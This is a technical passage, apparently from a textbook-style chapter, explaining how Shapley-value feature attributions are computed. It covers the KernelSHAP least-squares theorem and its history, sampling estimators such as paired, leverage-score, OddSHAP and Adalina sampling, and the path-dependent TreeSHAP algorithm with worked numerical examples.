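The linear model fits poorly, however. It assigns 5 to the landlord alone and 4 to the two peasants without a field, but both coalitions produce nothing. The Shapley values can be correct even when the regression has large errors. The errors arise because each player's contribution depends on who else is present, which no sum of separate contributions can reproduce.

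### History of the result

The theorem is much older than SHAP. Faigle and Grabisch (2016), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, credit Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau, who in 1988 solved the constrained problem for all positive weights that depend only on coalition size, with the Shapley value as one special case. (Faigle and Grabisch print the Shapley weight as C(M−2, s−1), but the correct weight is the reciprocal.) Dragan, in *The Least Square Values and the Shapley Value for Cooperative TU Games*, credits M. Keane with solving the least-squares problem in 1968. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge in a footnote that they came across the result from econometrics while preparing their paper. They added the link to LIME and used the regression to explain predictions.

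Faigle and Grabisch prove that every rule that is linear in v solves some least-squares problem of this kind, so the Shapley value is not special in this respect. For example, a fit with equal weights, a free base value and no constraints gives the Banzhaf value, which averages a player's contribution equally over all coalitions of the other players. In the farming example, the landlord would get 5.25 and each peasant 2.25, a total of 9.75 for a crop worth 9. The regression is therefore a way to compute the Shapley value, and using the Shapley kernel is justified only if using the Shapley value is.

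A reviewer of Lundberg and Lee's 2017 submission called the proof in its supplement "incomplete and hastily written". Part of the proof was a computer check for functions with up to ten inputs. The reviewer expected the check to compare the coefficients that each method applies to the values v(S), since matching coefficients would establish equality for every model with that number of inputs. Instead, the code compared the final attributions for particular test models, and some of the functions it called were missing. The reviewer later wrote that Lundberg and Lee had corrected the issues.

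Comparing coefficients works because both the Shapley values and the regression solution are linear in the values v(S). If two linear rules agree on every game in which only one coalition has a non-zero value, they agree on all games. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) proves the theorem this way.

In October 2025, van Batenburg published a full proof and identified a remaining gap in the argument from 2017. Lundberg and Lee had replaced the infinite weights with a finite number c and let c grow. They assumed that the solutions for finite c approach the solution of the problem with infinite weights. This assumption needs proof, because the limit of minimisers does not always minimise the limiting problem.

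Van Batenburg avoids the limit by imposing the constraints from the start. The constraints fix φ_0 and determine the last attribution from the others, which leaves M − 1 unknowns, just as the two-feature example left only φ_1. The matrix for these unknowns has 2(M − 1)/M on its diagonal and (M − 1)/M elsewhere. Its inverse has 1 on the diagonal and −1/(M − 1) elsewhere. Van Batenburg works out the coefficient of each v(S) case by case and obtains the Shapley formula.

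The 2017 conclusion was still correct. In the farming example, setting c = 1 gives the landlord 5.1, and setting c = 100 gives about 5.001, close to the exact value of 5. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) proves that replacing the constraints with a large weight yields the Shapley value.

Like the Shapley formula, the exact regression needs v(S) for all 2^M coalitions, but *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) describes two practical advantages of the regression. The matrix that turns coalition values into attributions doesn't depend on the input being explained, so it can be reused for any number of predictions. Each v(S) also helps to estimate all M attributions, which makes it attractive to approximate them by running the same regression on a sample of coalitions.

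## KernelSHAP with a limited number of model calls

With thirty features, a typical KernelSHAP run evaluates only about two thousand of the more than a billion possible coalitions. The attributions then depend partly on which coalitions are randomly sampled, so two runs on the same input can give different results.

### The procedure and its cost

For one explained input, the basic procedure has four steps:

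1. Compute v(∅) and v(N). These fix the base value and the total T = v(N) − v(∅).
2. Draw K coalitions at random, with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel. This means drawing a size s with probability proportional to 1/[s(M − s)], then picking any coalition of that size.
3. Evaluate v for each coalition. For marginal expectations, this takes one model call for each background row, with the features in S overwritten.
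4. Find the attributions that add up to T and minimise the sum of squared errors over the K draws.

Step 4 gives every draw equal weight because the coalitions are already sampled in proportion to the kernel. If they are drawn with other probabilities p(S), each squared error needs the weight π(|S|)/p(S).

Covert and Lee write the solution of step 4 in closed form. Let z be a column of M zeros and ones that marks the members of a drawn coalition, and let u(S) = v(S) − v(∅) be its gain. Then

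Â = (1/K) Σ z zᵀ

b̂ = (1/K) Σ z · u(S)

φ̂ = Â⁻¹ (b̂ − c·1)

Both sums run over the draws, and 1 is a column of ones. Entry (i, j) of Â is the share of draws that contain both features i and j. The number c is the value that makes the attributions add up to T.

In the worked example with marginal expectations, suppose four draws produce {1} three times and {2} once. Feature 1 adds 0.6 when it comes first and 1.0 when it comes last. The regression averages these numbers with weights of 3/4 and 1/4 instead of 1/2 each, so feature 1 gets 0.7 instead of 0.8, and feature 2 gets 0.4 instead of 0.3. The sum is still 1.1 because step 4 forces it to be, so a correct total is not evidence that the sample was large enough.

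The number of model calls is the number of coalitions times the number of background rows. The Alibi software library uses 2M + 2,048 coalitions by default, where M is the number of features, according to Seldon's documentation page *KernelSHAP*. The R package *kernelshap* uses 200 background rows by default. With 30 features, combining these settings requires 2,108 × 200 = 421,600 model calls to explain one input, and about 420 million for a thousand inputs. With 11 features or fewer, 2M + 2,048 covers every coalition, and the regression can be exact.

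### Enumeration and paired sampling

Independent draws often pick the same coalition more than once. With 30 features, the 30 coalitions that contain one feature and the 30 that leave one out carry 26% of the kernel's total weight, so about 550 of 2,108 draws would pick one of these 60 coalitions. Even a very large number of draws leaves some error, because the random counts never quite match the exact weights.

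*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) describes how the SHAP package avoids this. The package starts with the smallest and largest coalitions and works inwards, evaluating every coalition of a given size once if the budget for that size is large enough. In the example, it evaluates the 60 coalitions above and has 2,048 evaluations left. The kernel would assign about 375 of these to the 870 coalitions of size 2 or 28. That is too few to cover them all, so the package switches to sampling.

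Covert and Lee proposed a further improvement, paired sampling. For every coalition S it draws, KernelSHAP also evaluates the complement, which contains all the features outside S. The attributions must add up to T, so whatever the members of S do not receive goes to the complement. The two squared errors of a pair are therefore smallest when the members of S together receive

½ [ v(S) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v(N) − v(N∖S) ]

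This is the average of what S adds when it joins first and what it adds when it joins last. In the worked example, pairing guarantees equal numbers of {1} and {2}, so a single pair gives the exact answer of 0.8 and 0.3.

This average gives S the correct share of any interaction between two features. If both features are in S, then S gets the whole interaction whether it joins first or last. If only one is in S, then S gets none of the interaction when joining first and all of it when joining last, which averages to half. The Shapley value also splits such an interaction equally. So if v contains no interactions among three or more features, paired KernelSHAP is exact once it has enough different pairs to determine all the attributions. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) credits this result to *Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025).

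Pairing can also waste evaluations. Suppose v is 1 when at least two of three features are known, and −1 otherwise. Every coalition adds the same amount whether it joins before or after the other features, so its complement provides no new information. Using those evaluations on independently drawn coalitions instead would roughly halve the variance. In this example v(S) and v(N∖S) are always exact opposites, yet pairing does not help. The benefit of pairing therefore cannot be due to a negative correlation between these values, as *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* claims it is.

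Such cases seem uncommon in practice. Musco and Witter tested their own estimator with and without pairing, and pairing reduced the squared error by a factor of about four or more at every sample size they tried.

### The lasso and the 2017 experiment

KernelSHAP can also add a lasso penalty to the regression, which penalises the sum of the attributions' absolute values and sets many attributions to exactly zero. This can make the estimates much steadier if a model has many features but uses only a few. Seldon lists these settings: an automatic choice, the statistical criteria AIC and BIC, a fixed penalty, a fixed number of features such as ten, or no penalty.

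The lasso can introduce bias. A feature that it drops by mistake gets zero, and the remaining features share that feature's credit because the attributions must add up to a fixed total. If we allow only one feature in the worked example, feature 1 gets 1.1 and feature 2 gets 0, however many coalitions we evaluate. A limit of ten features also violates symmetry when eleven features matter equally, since one of them has to get zero.

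Lundberg and Lee tested KernelSHAP's efficiency in 2017, using the lasso with a correction for its bias. They explained one input for each of two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its input features and one that used only 3 of 100. For one feature in each tree, they repeated the estimate 200 times at each sample size and plotted the 10th and 90th percentiles. They compared KernelSHAP with LIME and with Shapley sampling values, a method that uses random feature orderings to estimate each feature's attribution separately.

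KernelSHAP needed fewer model evaluations than Shapley sampling for the same accuracy, particularly with the lasso. One reason is that Shapley sampling uses each evaluation for only one feature. LIME's values could differ considerably from the Shapley values, and more evaluations would not remove the difference, because it comes from LIME's weights.

The experiment covers only one feature of one input in each tree. The tree that uses only 3 of its 100 features is also the ideal case for the lasso, so the result is weak evidence of how KernelSHAP performs on models in which many features have small effects.

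### Bias, variance and statistical consistency

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many runs equals the true value. Its variance measures how much its estimates differ between runs. It is statistically consistent if it approaches the true value as the sample grows.

Covert and Lee proved that KernelSHAP without the lasso is consistent when v is bounded, because Â and b̂ approach their true values as K grows. They could not prove that it is unbiased. Both Â and b̂ are correct on average, but the formula multiplies b̂ by the inverse of Â, and the average of such a product may not equal the product of the averages.

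They therefore built an unbiased variant. The exact value that Â estimates depends only on the kernel, so it can be calculated without calling the model. Each feature has a one-half chance of appearing in a draw, and the kernel also determines the chance that two features appear together. The variant uses these exact probabilities and computes only b̂ from the sample.

This removes the bias but makes the estimates much noisier. For the four draws above, the unbiased variant gives feature 1 an attribution of 1.425, compared with KernelSHAP's 0.7 and the true value of 0.8. With K draws, the standard deviation is 1.25/√K for the unbiased variant and 0.2/√K for KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP's error comes only from the interaction between the two features, because a linear function fits everything else. The unbiased variant's error depends on the size of v, so adding 10 to every model output would raise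 that variant's standard deviation to 11.25/√K but leave KernelSHAP's unchanged.

Covert and Lee found the same pattern with real data. They estimated the attributions for one prediction from a census income dataset 250 times, and nearly all the error of both estimators was variance. They then compared how many samples each estimator needed to reach a given accuracy, using 100 predictions from each of four datasets. The table shows these numbers relative to the fastest estimator:

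| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| KernelSHAP | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Unbiased, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |

Pairing made KernelSHAP about nine times faster on average. The unbiased variant is mainly useful for theory, and KernelSHAP's lower variance outweighs its possible bias.

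Covert and Lee also claim that, for every v, pairing lowers the variance of each Shapley value estimated by the unbiased variant. Their proof covers the entries of b̂, but not the attributions calculated from them. The example with three features and outputs of 1 and −1 contradicts the claim, because pairing doubles the variance of the attributions for the same number of evaluations. In *Adalina*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) derive the exact condition under which pairing reduces the total squared error of unbiased estimators of this kind. This condition always holds if v never changes sign, but can fail if v does.

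The variance falls in proportion to 1/K, so halving the typical error takes four times as many draws. Covert and Lee use this relationship to decide when to stop sampling. They run several smaller estimates alongside the main one, measure the variance between them, and scale it down to the full sample size. They suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation is below, for example, 1% of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. In the worked example that gap is 0.5, so KernelSHAP would need 1,600 unpaired draws and the unbiased variant 62,500.

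### Leverage-score sampling

KernelSHAP draws coalitions in proportion to their weight in the regression. Musco and Witter argue that this is only a rule of thumb, and their method, Leverage SHAP, draws coalitions in proportion to their leverage scores instead. A leverage score measures how strongly one row of a regression can influence the fit. Musco and Witter prove that, for this regression, a coalition of size s has a score of 1/C(M,s), where C(M,s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The scores for each size sum to 1, so Leverage SHAP draws every size equally often. With ten features, KernelSHAP takes 39% of its draws from sizes 1 and 9, compared with 22% for Leverage SHAP.

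To keep the target the same, Leverage SHAP reweights the squared errors. It also uses pairing and avoids drawing the same coalition twice. Musco and Witter prove that about M log(M/δ) + M/(εδ) evaluations, up to a constant factor, bring the regression's squared error within a factor 1 + ε of its minimum with probability 1 − δ. The error in the attributions then satisfies

‖φ̂ − φ‖² ≤ ε γ ‖φ‖²

where ‖φ‖² is the sum of the squared attributions. The number γ is the part of v that the best linear fit misses, relative to the part it captures. If v is close to additive, γ is small and a modest sample is enough.

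They tested the methods on eight datasets from the SHAP package, using models of 100 boosted trees, for which TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values. They measured the relative squared error, ‖φ̂ − φ‖²/‖φ‖², over 100 runs. With ten evaluated coalitions per feature, the median error on the Adult census data was 0.041 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.0049 for the SHAP package's version and 0.0010 for Leverage SHAP. On a dataset about crime in US communities, the medians were 0.088, 0.016 and 0.009. Across all datasets, Leverage SHAP's error was about half that of the SHAP package. Most of the improvement over basic KernelSHAP therefore came from pairing and enumeration, which the SHAP package already had.

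### Correcting a surrogate model

The unbiased variant is noisy because v is large, so one remedy is to subtract the predictable part of v first. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, do this with a second model g, which predicts v(S) from the list of features in S. By the additivity property,

φ(v) = φ(g) + φ(v − g)

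One method approximates v with a model g whose Shapley values can be computed exactly, such as a linear function or a set of decision trees. It then uses sampling to estimate only the Shapley values of the remainder v − g. If g predicts v well, the remainder is small and so is the sampling noise.

To keep the estimate unbiased, the coalitions used for the correction must differ from those used to fit g. Witter and colleagues split the sample into ten parts, fit g on nine, correct it on the tenth, and repeat this for each part. Without the split, the correction for a linear g is always zero, and the method is identical to Leverage SHAP.

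They prove that a sample proportional to the number of features is enough to keep the squared error within a chosen fraction of g's weighted error. In tests on eight datasets with 40 coalitions per feature, the tree version had a mean relative squared error of 0.000135, against 0.00046 for Leverage SHAP, 0.00088 for the SHAP package's KernelSHAP and 0.0015 for a method based on random orders. It beat Leverage SHAP on seven of the eight datasets. The explained models were neural networks for datasets with fewer than 30 features and random forests, which favour a tree surrogate, for the others. With very small samples, the tree version did worse than KernelSHAP.

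The correction is essential for consistency. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that the fitted trees may not match v exactly, even after every coalition has been evaluated. An uncorrected surrogate can therefore converge to the wrong attributions.

### Polynomials and odd functions

PolySHAP, the method of Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, keeps the regression but adds terms for interactions. In the worked example, the marginal gains fit the polynomial

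u(S) = 0.6 z_1 + 0.1 z_2 + 0.4 z_1 z_2

where z_1 and z_2 are 1 for known features and 0 for missing ones. PolySHAP divides each interaction term equally among its features, which gives 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 and 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Its inventors prove that this recovers the exact Shapley values once the regression includes all coalitions, whichever interaction terms it contains.

The sample must contain more coalitions than the polynomial has terms, which is difficult because thirty features have 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. With paired sampling, however, the pairs can be left out, because a linear regression gives exactly the same attributions as one that also includes every pair.

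Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why, by splitting v into two parts:

v_odd(S) = ½ [ v(S) − v(N∖S) ]

v_even(S) = ½ [ v(S) + v(N∖S) ]

The even part does not affect the Shapley values because it gives every coalition the same value as its complement. Whatever a feature adds in one order of the features, it therefore subtracts in the reverse order, and the average is zero. In the worked example, v_odd is −0.55 with no features known, 0.25 with only feature 1, −0.25 with only feature 2 and 0.55 with both. These values still give attributions of 0.8 and 0.3.

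With paired sampling, the regression fits the odd and even parts separately, so a poor fit to the even part does not make the attributions less accurate. This extends PolySHAP's result. With pairing, adding all four-way terms to a polynomial that already has all terms up to three-way leaves the attributions unchanged.

The OddSHAP estimator fits only odd terms. It first fits boosted trees to the sampled values and uses them to find the strongest interactions among odd numbers of features. It then runs a regression with those interactions and the single features. OddSHAP is consistent, but under its standard setting it needs at least ten coalitions per feature. With fewer, it returns the Shapley values of the trees.

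Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues compared the estimators on 30 predictions from each of eight models, with about 100 coalitions per feature. The table gives the mean squared error for five of the models, in units of 10⁻⁵:

| Explained model | Features | Leverage SHAP | PolySHAP with triples | Corrected tree surrogate | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, language model | 14 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
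| Real estate, trees | 15 | 34 | 0.032 | 1.3 | 0.051 |
| Images, vision transformer | 16 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Breast cancer, trees | 30 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 30 | 0.42 |
| Health survey, trees | 79 | 62 | not run | 24 | 5.8 |

On the other three models, which had 60 to 101 features, OddSHAP had the lowest error of the methods tested. The corrected tree surrogate was better than OddSHAP for both neural networks. A fixed list of coalitions, which assumes no interactions among five or more features, had an error of 0.064 on the breast cancer model but 160 on the film reviews.

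Excluding model calls, OddSHAP's computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of evaluated coalitions, so it is most useful when each model call is slow.

### Adalina

Regression methods store a matrix with a row and a column for every feature, which takes a lot of memory when there are thousands of features. Li and colleagues' method, Adalina, stores only a few running averages per feature. It starts from the unbiased variant and subtracts the average of the sampled values v(S) from each value. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the Shapley values, but it makes the numbers smaller and therefore less noisy. For the four draws in the worked example, Adalina gives feature 1 about 0.74, compared with 1.425 from the unbiased variant.

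Li and colleagues prove that if v is bounded, evaluating it a number of times proportional to (M/ε²)·log(1/δ) keeps the distance ‖φ̂ − φ‖ below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Their sampling probabilities lie between those of KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP.

The tests of Adalina used boosted trees for twelve datasets with 32 to 3,072 features, mostly with 1,000 coalitions per feature. Adalina performed consistently well for related measures such as the Banzhaf value. For the Shapley value, a version of unbiased KernelSHAP that subtracts an amount proportional to coalition size was sometimes much more accurate than Adalina. The comparison included only methods with similarly low memory use, which left out Leverage SHAP's regression and OddSHAP.

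### Why more samples do not change the target

All these estimators take v as given. Musco and Witter note that their method and its guarantees do not depend on how v treats missing features. In the *shapiq* software package (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024), the same estimators can run on marginal or conditional expectations.

The reported errors therefore measure the distance to the exact Shapley values of whichever v the test used. Witter and colleagues filled in missing features from a single baseline. The tests of OddSHAP on tabular data used marginal expectations over 50 background rows, and the tests of Adalina used the averages from path-dependent TreeSHAP. None of these errors measures the distance to the conditional Shapley values.

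The marginal and conditional answers can differ by more than the sampling error. In the worked example, they differ by a relative squared error of about 0.06. With only ten coalitions per feature, the SHAP package's KernelSHAP had a mean error of at most 0.023 on each of Musco and Witter's eight datasets.

Evaluating more coalitions reduces only the sampling error. To get conditional Shapley values, we have to change how step 3 fills in the missing features.

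## How path-dependent TreeSHAP works

KernelSHAP uses only a model's outputs, so with many features it has to sample coalitions. For a model made of decision trees, an algorithm can use the trees' structure to account for every coalition exactly. Path-dependent TreeSHAP does this without background data, because the trees already store the numbers it needs.

A decision tree tests one feature at each split, starting at the root, and sends the input left or right depending on whether the feature's value is above a threshold. The input ends at a leaf, which holds the prediction. An ensemble combines many trees. A random forest averages their outputs, while a boosted model, such as one trained with the XGBoost library, adds them up. By the additivity property, an ensemble's Shapley values are the average or sum of its trees' Shapley values, so TreeSHAP can compute them one tree at a time.

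Most tree software also records each node's cover, the number of training samples that reached it. The model from the worked example, x1(1 + x2), fits in a tree with two splits. Trained on the ten rows of data, it has these covers:

| Node | Cover | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 10 | split on feature 1 |
| x1 = 0 | 5 | leaf with value 0 |
| x1 = 1 | 5 | split on feature 2 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0 | 1 | leaf with value 1 |
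| x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | 4 | leaf with value 2 |

### The slow recursion

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, start with a simple way to compute v(S), which they call Algorithm 1. It sends a weight of 1 down from the root:

- At a split on a known feature, the whole weight follows the explained input.
- At a split on a missing feature, the weight divides between the two branches in proportion to their covers.
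- At each leaf, the algorithm multiplies the weight that arrives by the leaf's value. The sum over all leaves is v(S).

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Linear TreeShap* that C4.5, an older program for training decision trees, treated missing values similarly.

For the explained input (1,1), suppose only feature 2 is known. At the root, half the weight goes to the leaf with value 0. The other half reaches the split on feature 2 and follows the explained input to the leaf with value 2, so v({2}) = 0.5·0 + 0.5·2 = 1.0. If only feature 1 is known, the whole weight goes to the split on feature 2 and divides there, so v({1}) = 0.2·1 + 0.8·2 = 1.8. With no features known, v(∅) = 0.5·0 + 0.5·1.8 = 0.9, and with both known, the result is the prediction, 2. The Shapley values are therefore

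φ_1 = ½(1.8 − 0.9) + ½(2 − 1.0) = 0.95

φ_2 = ½(1.0 − 0.9) + ½(2 − 1.8) = 0.15

These attributions add up to 1.1, as they should, but they match neither the marginal answer (0.8, 0.3) nor the conditional one (0.65, 0.45). Lundberg and colleagues nevertheless present the recursion as an estimate of the conditional expectation.

### Running all coalitions at once

Algorithm 1 has to start again for every coalition. The fast algorithm goes through the tree once and keeps track of all coalitions together. To see how, consider a single leaf and the path leading to it. Each feature on the path has two numbers:

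- z, the fraction of the weight that gets past the feature's splits when the feature is missing. This is a ratio of covers.
- o, the fraction that gets past them when the feature is known. This is 1 if the explained input goes the same way as the path, and 0 otherwise.

The weight that coalition S sends to the leaf is the product of o for the path's known features and z for its missing ones. Adding feature i to S replaces z_i with o_i in this product. The leaf's contribution to φ_i is therefore

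(leaf value) · (o_i − z_i) · W_i

where W_i is the Shapley-weighted sum, over all coalitions of the other features on the path, of the product of their fractions. Features that do not appear on the path are dummies for this leaf and get nothing from it.

For each feature on a path with d features, there are 2^(d−1) coalitions of the other features. The Shapley weight of a coalition depends only on its size, so TreeSHAP can store one total for each size. Lundberg and colleagues note that a single total for all sizes would not work because coalitions of different sizes need different weights.

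For a path with m features so far, let w_k be the total for coalitions with k known features, already multiplied by k!(m − k)!/(m + 1)!. Before the first split there are no features, and w_0 = 1. When the path reaches a split on a new feature with fractions z and o, the EXTEND step updates the totals:

new w_k = z · w_k · (m + 1 − k)/(m + 2) + o · w_(k−1) · k/(m + 2)

The first term covers coalitions that leave the new feature out, and the second covers those that include it. The two fractions at the end adjust the Shapley weights to the longer path. Totals for coalition sizes that do not exist are zero.

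At the leaf, the algorithm computes W_i for every feature i on the path. The UNWIND step removes feature i by solving the EXTEND equation backwards, and W_i is the sum of the remaining totals. Because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, UNWIND can remove any feature, not just the last one added.

### A trace by hand

In the example, the explained input goes right at the root, where half the training samples also went right. Feature 1 therefore has z = 0.5 and o = 1 on the right branch. EXTEND turns the starting total of 1 into

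w_0 = 0.5 · 1 · 1/2 = 0.25

w_1 = 1 · 1 · 1/2 = 0.5

At the second split, four of the five remaining samples went to the leaf with value 2, as the explained input does. Feature 2 has z = 0.8 and o = 1 there, and EXTEND gives

w_0 = 0.8 · 0.25 · 2/3 = 2/15

w_1 = 0.8 · 0.5 · 1/3 + 1 · 0.25 · 1/3 = 13/60

w_2 = 1 · 0.5 · 2/3 = 1/3

To find feature 1's share, UNWIND starts with the largest coalition size. Only coalitions that include feature 1 contribute to w_2, so removing feature 1 gives a total of (1/3)·(3/2) = 0.5 for one known feature. Coalitions that leave feature 1 out contribute 0.5·0.5·1/3 = 1/12 to w_1. Subtracting this from w_1 leaves 2/15, and multiplying by 3 gives a total of 0.4 for no known features. The sum of the two totals, W_1, is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the leaf adds 2·(1 − 0.5)·0.9 = 0.9 to φ_1.

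The other leaves work the same way:

| Leaf value | z_1, o_1 | z_2, o_2 | W_1 | Added to φ_1 | W_2 | Added to φ_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0 | not on path | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5, 1 | 0.2, 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.5, 1 | 0.8, 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.3 |

The totals are 0.95 and 0.15, the same as from the slow recursion. The leaf with value 1 lowers φ_2 because knowing that x2 = 1 rules that leaf out.

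### Repeated splits on one feature

A path can test the same feature more than once. Suppose a tree splits on age at 30 and, among those over 30, again at 50. If 60% of the training samples are over 30 and 25% of those are over 50, then for the over-50 branch, age has z = 0.6·0.25 = 0.15, and o = 1 only if the person is over 50.

If the algorithm called EXTEND separately for each split on age, it would treat age as two features and include coalitions in which age is known at one split and missing at the other. Instead, it uses UNWIND to remove the entry from the earlier split, then calls EXTEND with the combined fractions, so each feature has only one entry on the path.

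### Why the cost falls

The slow recursion may visit every node of a tree, and a tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes. Repeating it for 2^M coalitions and T trees takes O(TL2^M) time. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) gives the same running time and already contained both the slow recursion and a faster algorithm.

TreeSHAP removes the exponential term in two steps. First, a leaf depends only on the features along its path, of which there are at most D, the depth of the tree, so each leaf needs at most 2^D coalitions instead of 2^M. Second, the algorithm stores one total for each coalition size instead of handling each coalition separately, which takes at most D + 1 numbers per leaf.

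Yang (2021) works out the algorithm's running time in *Fast TreeSHAP*. Each call to EXTEND or UNWIND goes through the possible subset sizes once, so it takes O(D) time. The algorithm calls EXTEND once at each node, and at each leaf it calls UNWIND once for every feature on the path. Each leaf therefore takes O(D²) time, and the whole ensemble takes O(TLD²). Without UNWIND, the algorithm would have to rebuild the totals separately for each feature, taking O(D³) time per leaf.

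A full tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves. With 1,000 such trees and 100 features, T·L·2^M is about 10^36, while T·L·D² is about 10^8. Lundberg and colleagues reported that explaining an XGBoost model of this size took 0.08 seconds.

### The Saabas method

Before TreeSHAP, Ando Saabas proposed a simpler way to explain a tree's prediction. His method follows the input once from the root to its leaf. At each split, it credits the split's feature with the change in the average training prediction. However, it considers the features only in the order they appear on that path.

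Lundberg and colleagues use two trees that predict a risk score from fever and cough to demonstrate the problem. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common. In model A, the score is 80 with both symptoms and 0 otherwise. Model B gives the same score as model A, plus 10 whenever there is a cough. Model A splits on fever first, and model B splits on cough first.

For a patient with both symptoms, model A's average rises from 20 to 40 at the fever split and to 80 at the cough split. The Saabas method therefore gives fever 20 and cough 40. In model B the average rises from 25 to 50 at the cough split and to 90 at the fever split:

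| Model | Method | Fever | Cough | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Saabas | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| A | TreeSHAP | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| B | Saabas | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| B | TreeSHAP | 30 | 35 | 65 |

Cough matters more in model B than in model A, but its Saabas attribution falls from 40 in model A to 25 in model B, which violates the consistency axiom. Its TreeSHAP attribution rises from 30 to 35.

Using the same order for every model would satisfy consistency, as in the counterexample to Theorem 1, but the Saabas method's order depends on the tree. If model B split on fever first, it could make the same predictions, but the Saabas method would attribute 45 to cough instead of 25.

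Lundberg and colleagues also showed model A to 34 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to divide the 60 points between the symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split. Fewer people gave more points to fever, and fewer still gave more to cough, which is what the Saabas method does. As in the 2017 sickness study, the two symptoms are interchangeable, so this result counts against the Saabas method but does not favour Shapley values in particular.

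Another test used a model that scored the sentiment of tweets about airlines. For each of 2,928 tweets, Lundberg and colleagues found the feature with the most negative attribution and replaced its value with that feature's value in a random training tweet. A good attribution method should find features whose replacement raises the score. Replacing the features identified by TreeSHAP produced a larger total increase than replacing those identified by the Saabas method or by any of three global measures of feature importance.

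### Fast TreeSHAP

Explaining one prediction is quick, but companies may need to explain millions. Yang, who worked at LinkedIn, estimated that explaining 20 million predictions from a forest of 400 trees of depth 12 could take 15 hours on a server with 100 processor cores.

Yang's Fast TreeSHAP v1 skips coalitions that contribute nothing. If the explained input fails a feature's test on a path, that feature has o = 0, so no coalition that includes it sends weight to the leaf. The algorithm stores totals only for the features whose tests the input passes, and keeps a single product of the z values for the rest. If the input passes about half the tests, both the number of UNWIND calls and the length of each call fall by half. This would make the algorithm four times faster, but other steps also take time, and the measured speed-up was about 1.5 times.

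Fast TreeSHAP v2 uses more memory to save time. For each leaf, it calculates the necessary sums for every subset of the features on the path and stores them in a table. Explaining a prediction then requires only a lookup for each feature. Building the tables takes O(TL2^D·D) time, and using them to explain n predictions takes O(nTLD). The tables save time overall when n exceeds about 2^(D+1)/D, which is 205 predictions at depth 10 and 2,341 at depth 14. The tables for one full tree take up 8 MB at depth 10 and 2 GB at depth 14.

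Yang compared the algorithms on random forests of 100 trees, explaining 10,000 predictions on a single core. For census income data and trees of depth 12, the original algorithm took 480 seconds, v1 took 334 and v2 took 161. At depth 16, building the tables took longer, and v2's speedup over the original fell from 3 times to 2.2 times. The new algorithms' attributions differed from the original's by at most about 10⁻¹³, which is ordinary rounding error.

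### Linear TreeSHAP

Yu and colleagues removed one factor of D from the cost without storing large tables. Their method represents the coalition totals as a polynomial. For the leaf with value 2 in the example, an equivalent version of this polynomial is

(0.5 + y)(0.8 + y) = 0.4 + 1.3y + y²

Each feature contributes a factor z + o·y, and in the product of these factors, the coefficient of y^k is the total weight from coalitions with k known features. In this form, EXTEND multiplies the product by a factor, and UNWIND divides it by one of its factors.

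Leaves below the same split share part of their path, so adding their polynomials together and dividing only once saves time. However, their paths may contain different numbers of features, and the Shapley weights depend on that number. Yu and colleagues therefore multiply the shorter polynomials by 1 + y until the degrees match. This is equivalent to adding dummy features, which leaves the Shapley values unchanged. The algorithm then does O(D) work at each node instead of O(D²) at each leaf, for a total of O(TLD).

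Linear TreeSHAP stores each polynomial as its values at a fixed set of points, rather than as coefficients, to make multiplication and division fast. Computing Shapley values from these stored values uses the inverse of a matrix that becomes very sensitive to rounding as trees get deeper. In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) found that small errors could grow by a factor of more than 100,000 at depth 20. They also found that Linear TreeSHAP's numerical error was up to 10^15 times that of their algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap.

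### Quadrature methods

TreeGrad-Shap avoids both the coefficients and the matrix. Imagine that every feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Their order of arrival is then a random order, as in Shapley's definition. If feature i arrives at time t, each other feature has probability t of having arrived already. For one leaf, averaging over t gives

W_i = ∫₀¹ Π_(j≠i) [ (1 − t)·z_j + t·o_j ] dt

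with the product running over the other features on the path. In the example, W_1 for the leaf with value 2 is the integral of 0.8 + 0.2t, which is 0.9, as before.

The expression inside the integral is a polynomial in t, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature can integrate it exactly by taking a weighted average of its values at a few points. With n points, the quadrature is exact up to degree 2n − 1, so a path with d different features needs about d/2 points. The example needs only one, at t = 0.5, where 0.8 + 0.2t is 0.9. All the factors lie between 0 and 1, and the calculation adds only positive terms, which keeps rounding errors small. UNWIND, by contrast, repeatedly subtracts numbers that may be almost equal and uses each result in the next step.

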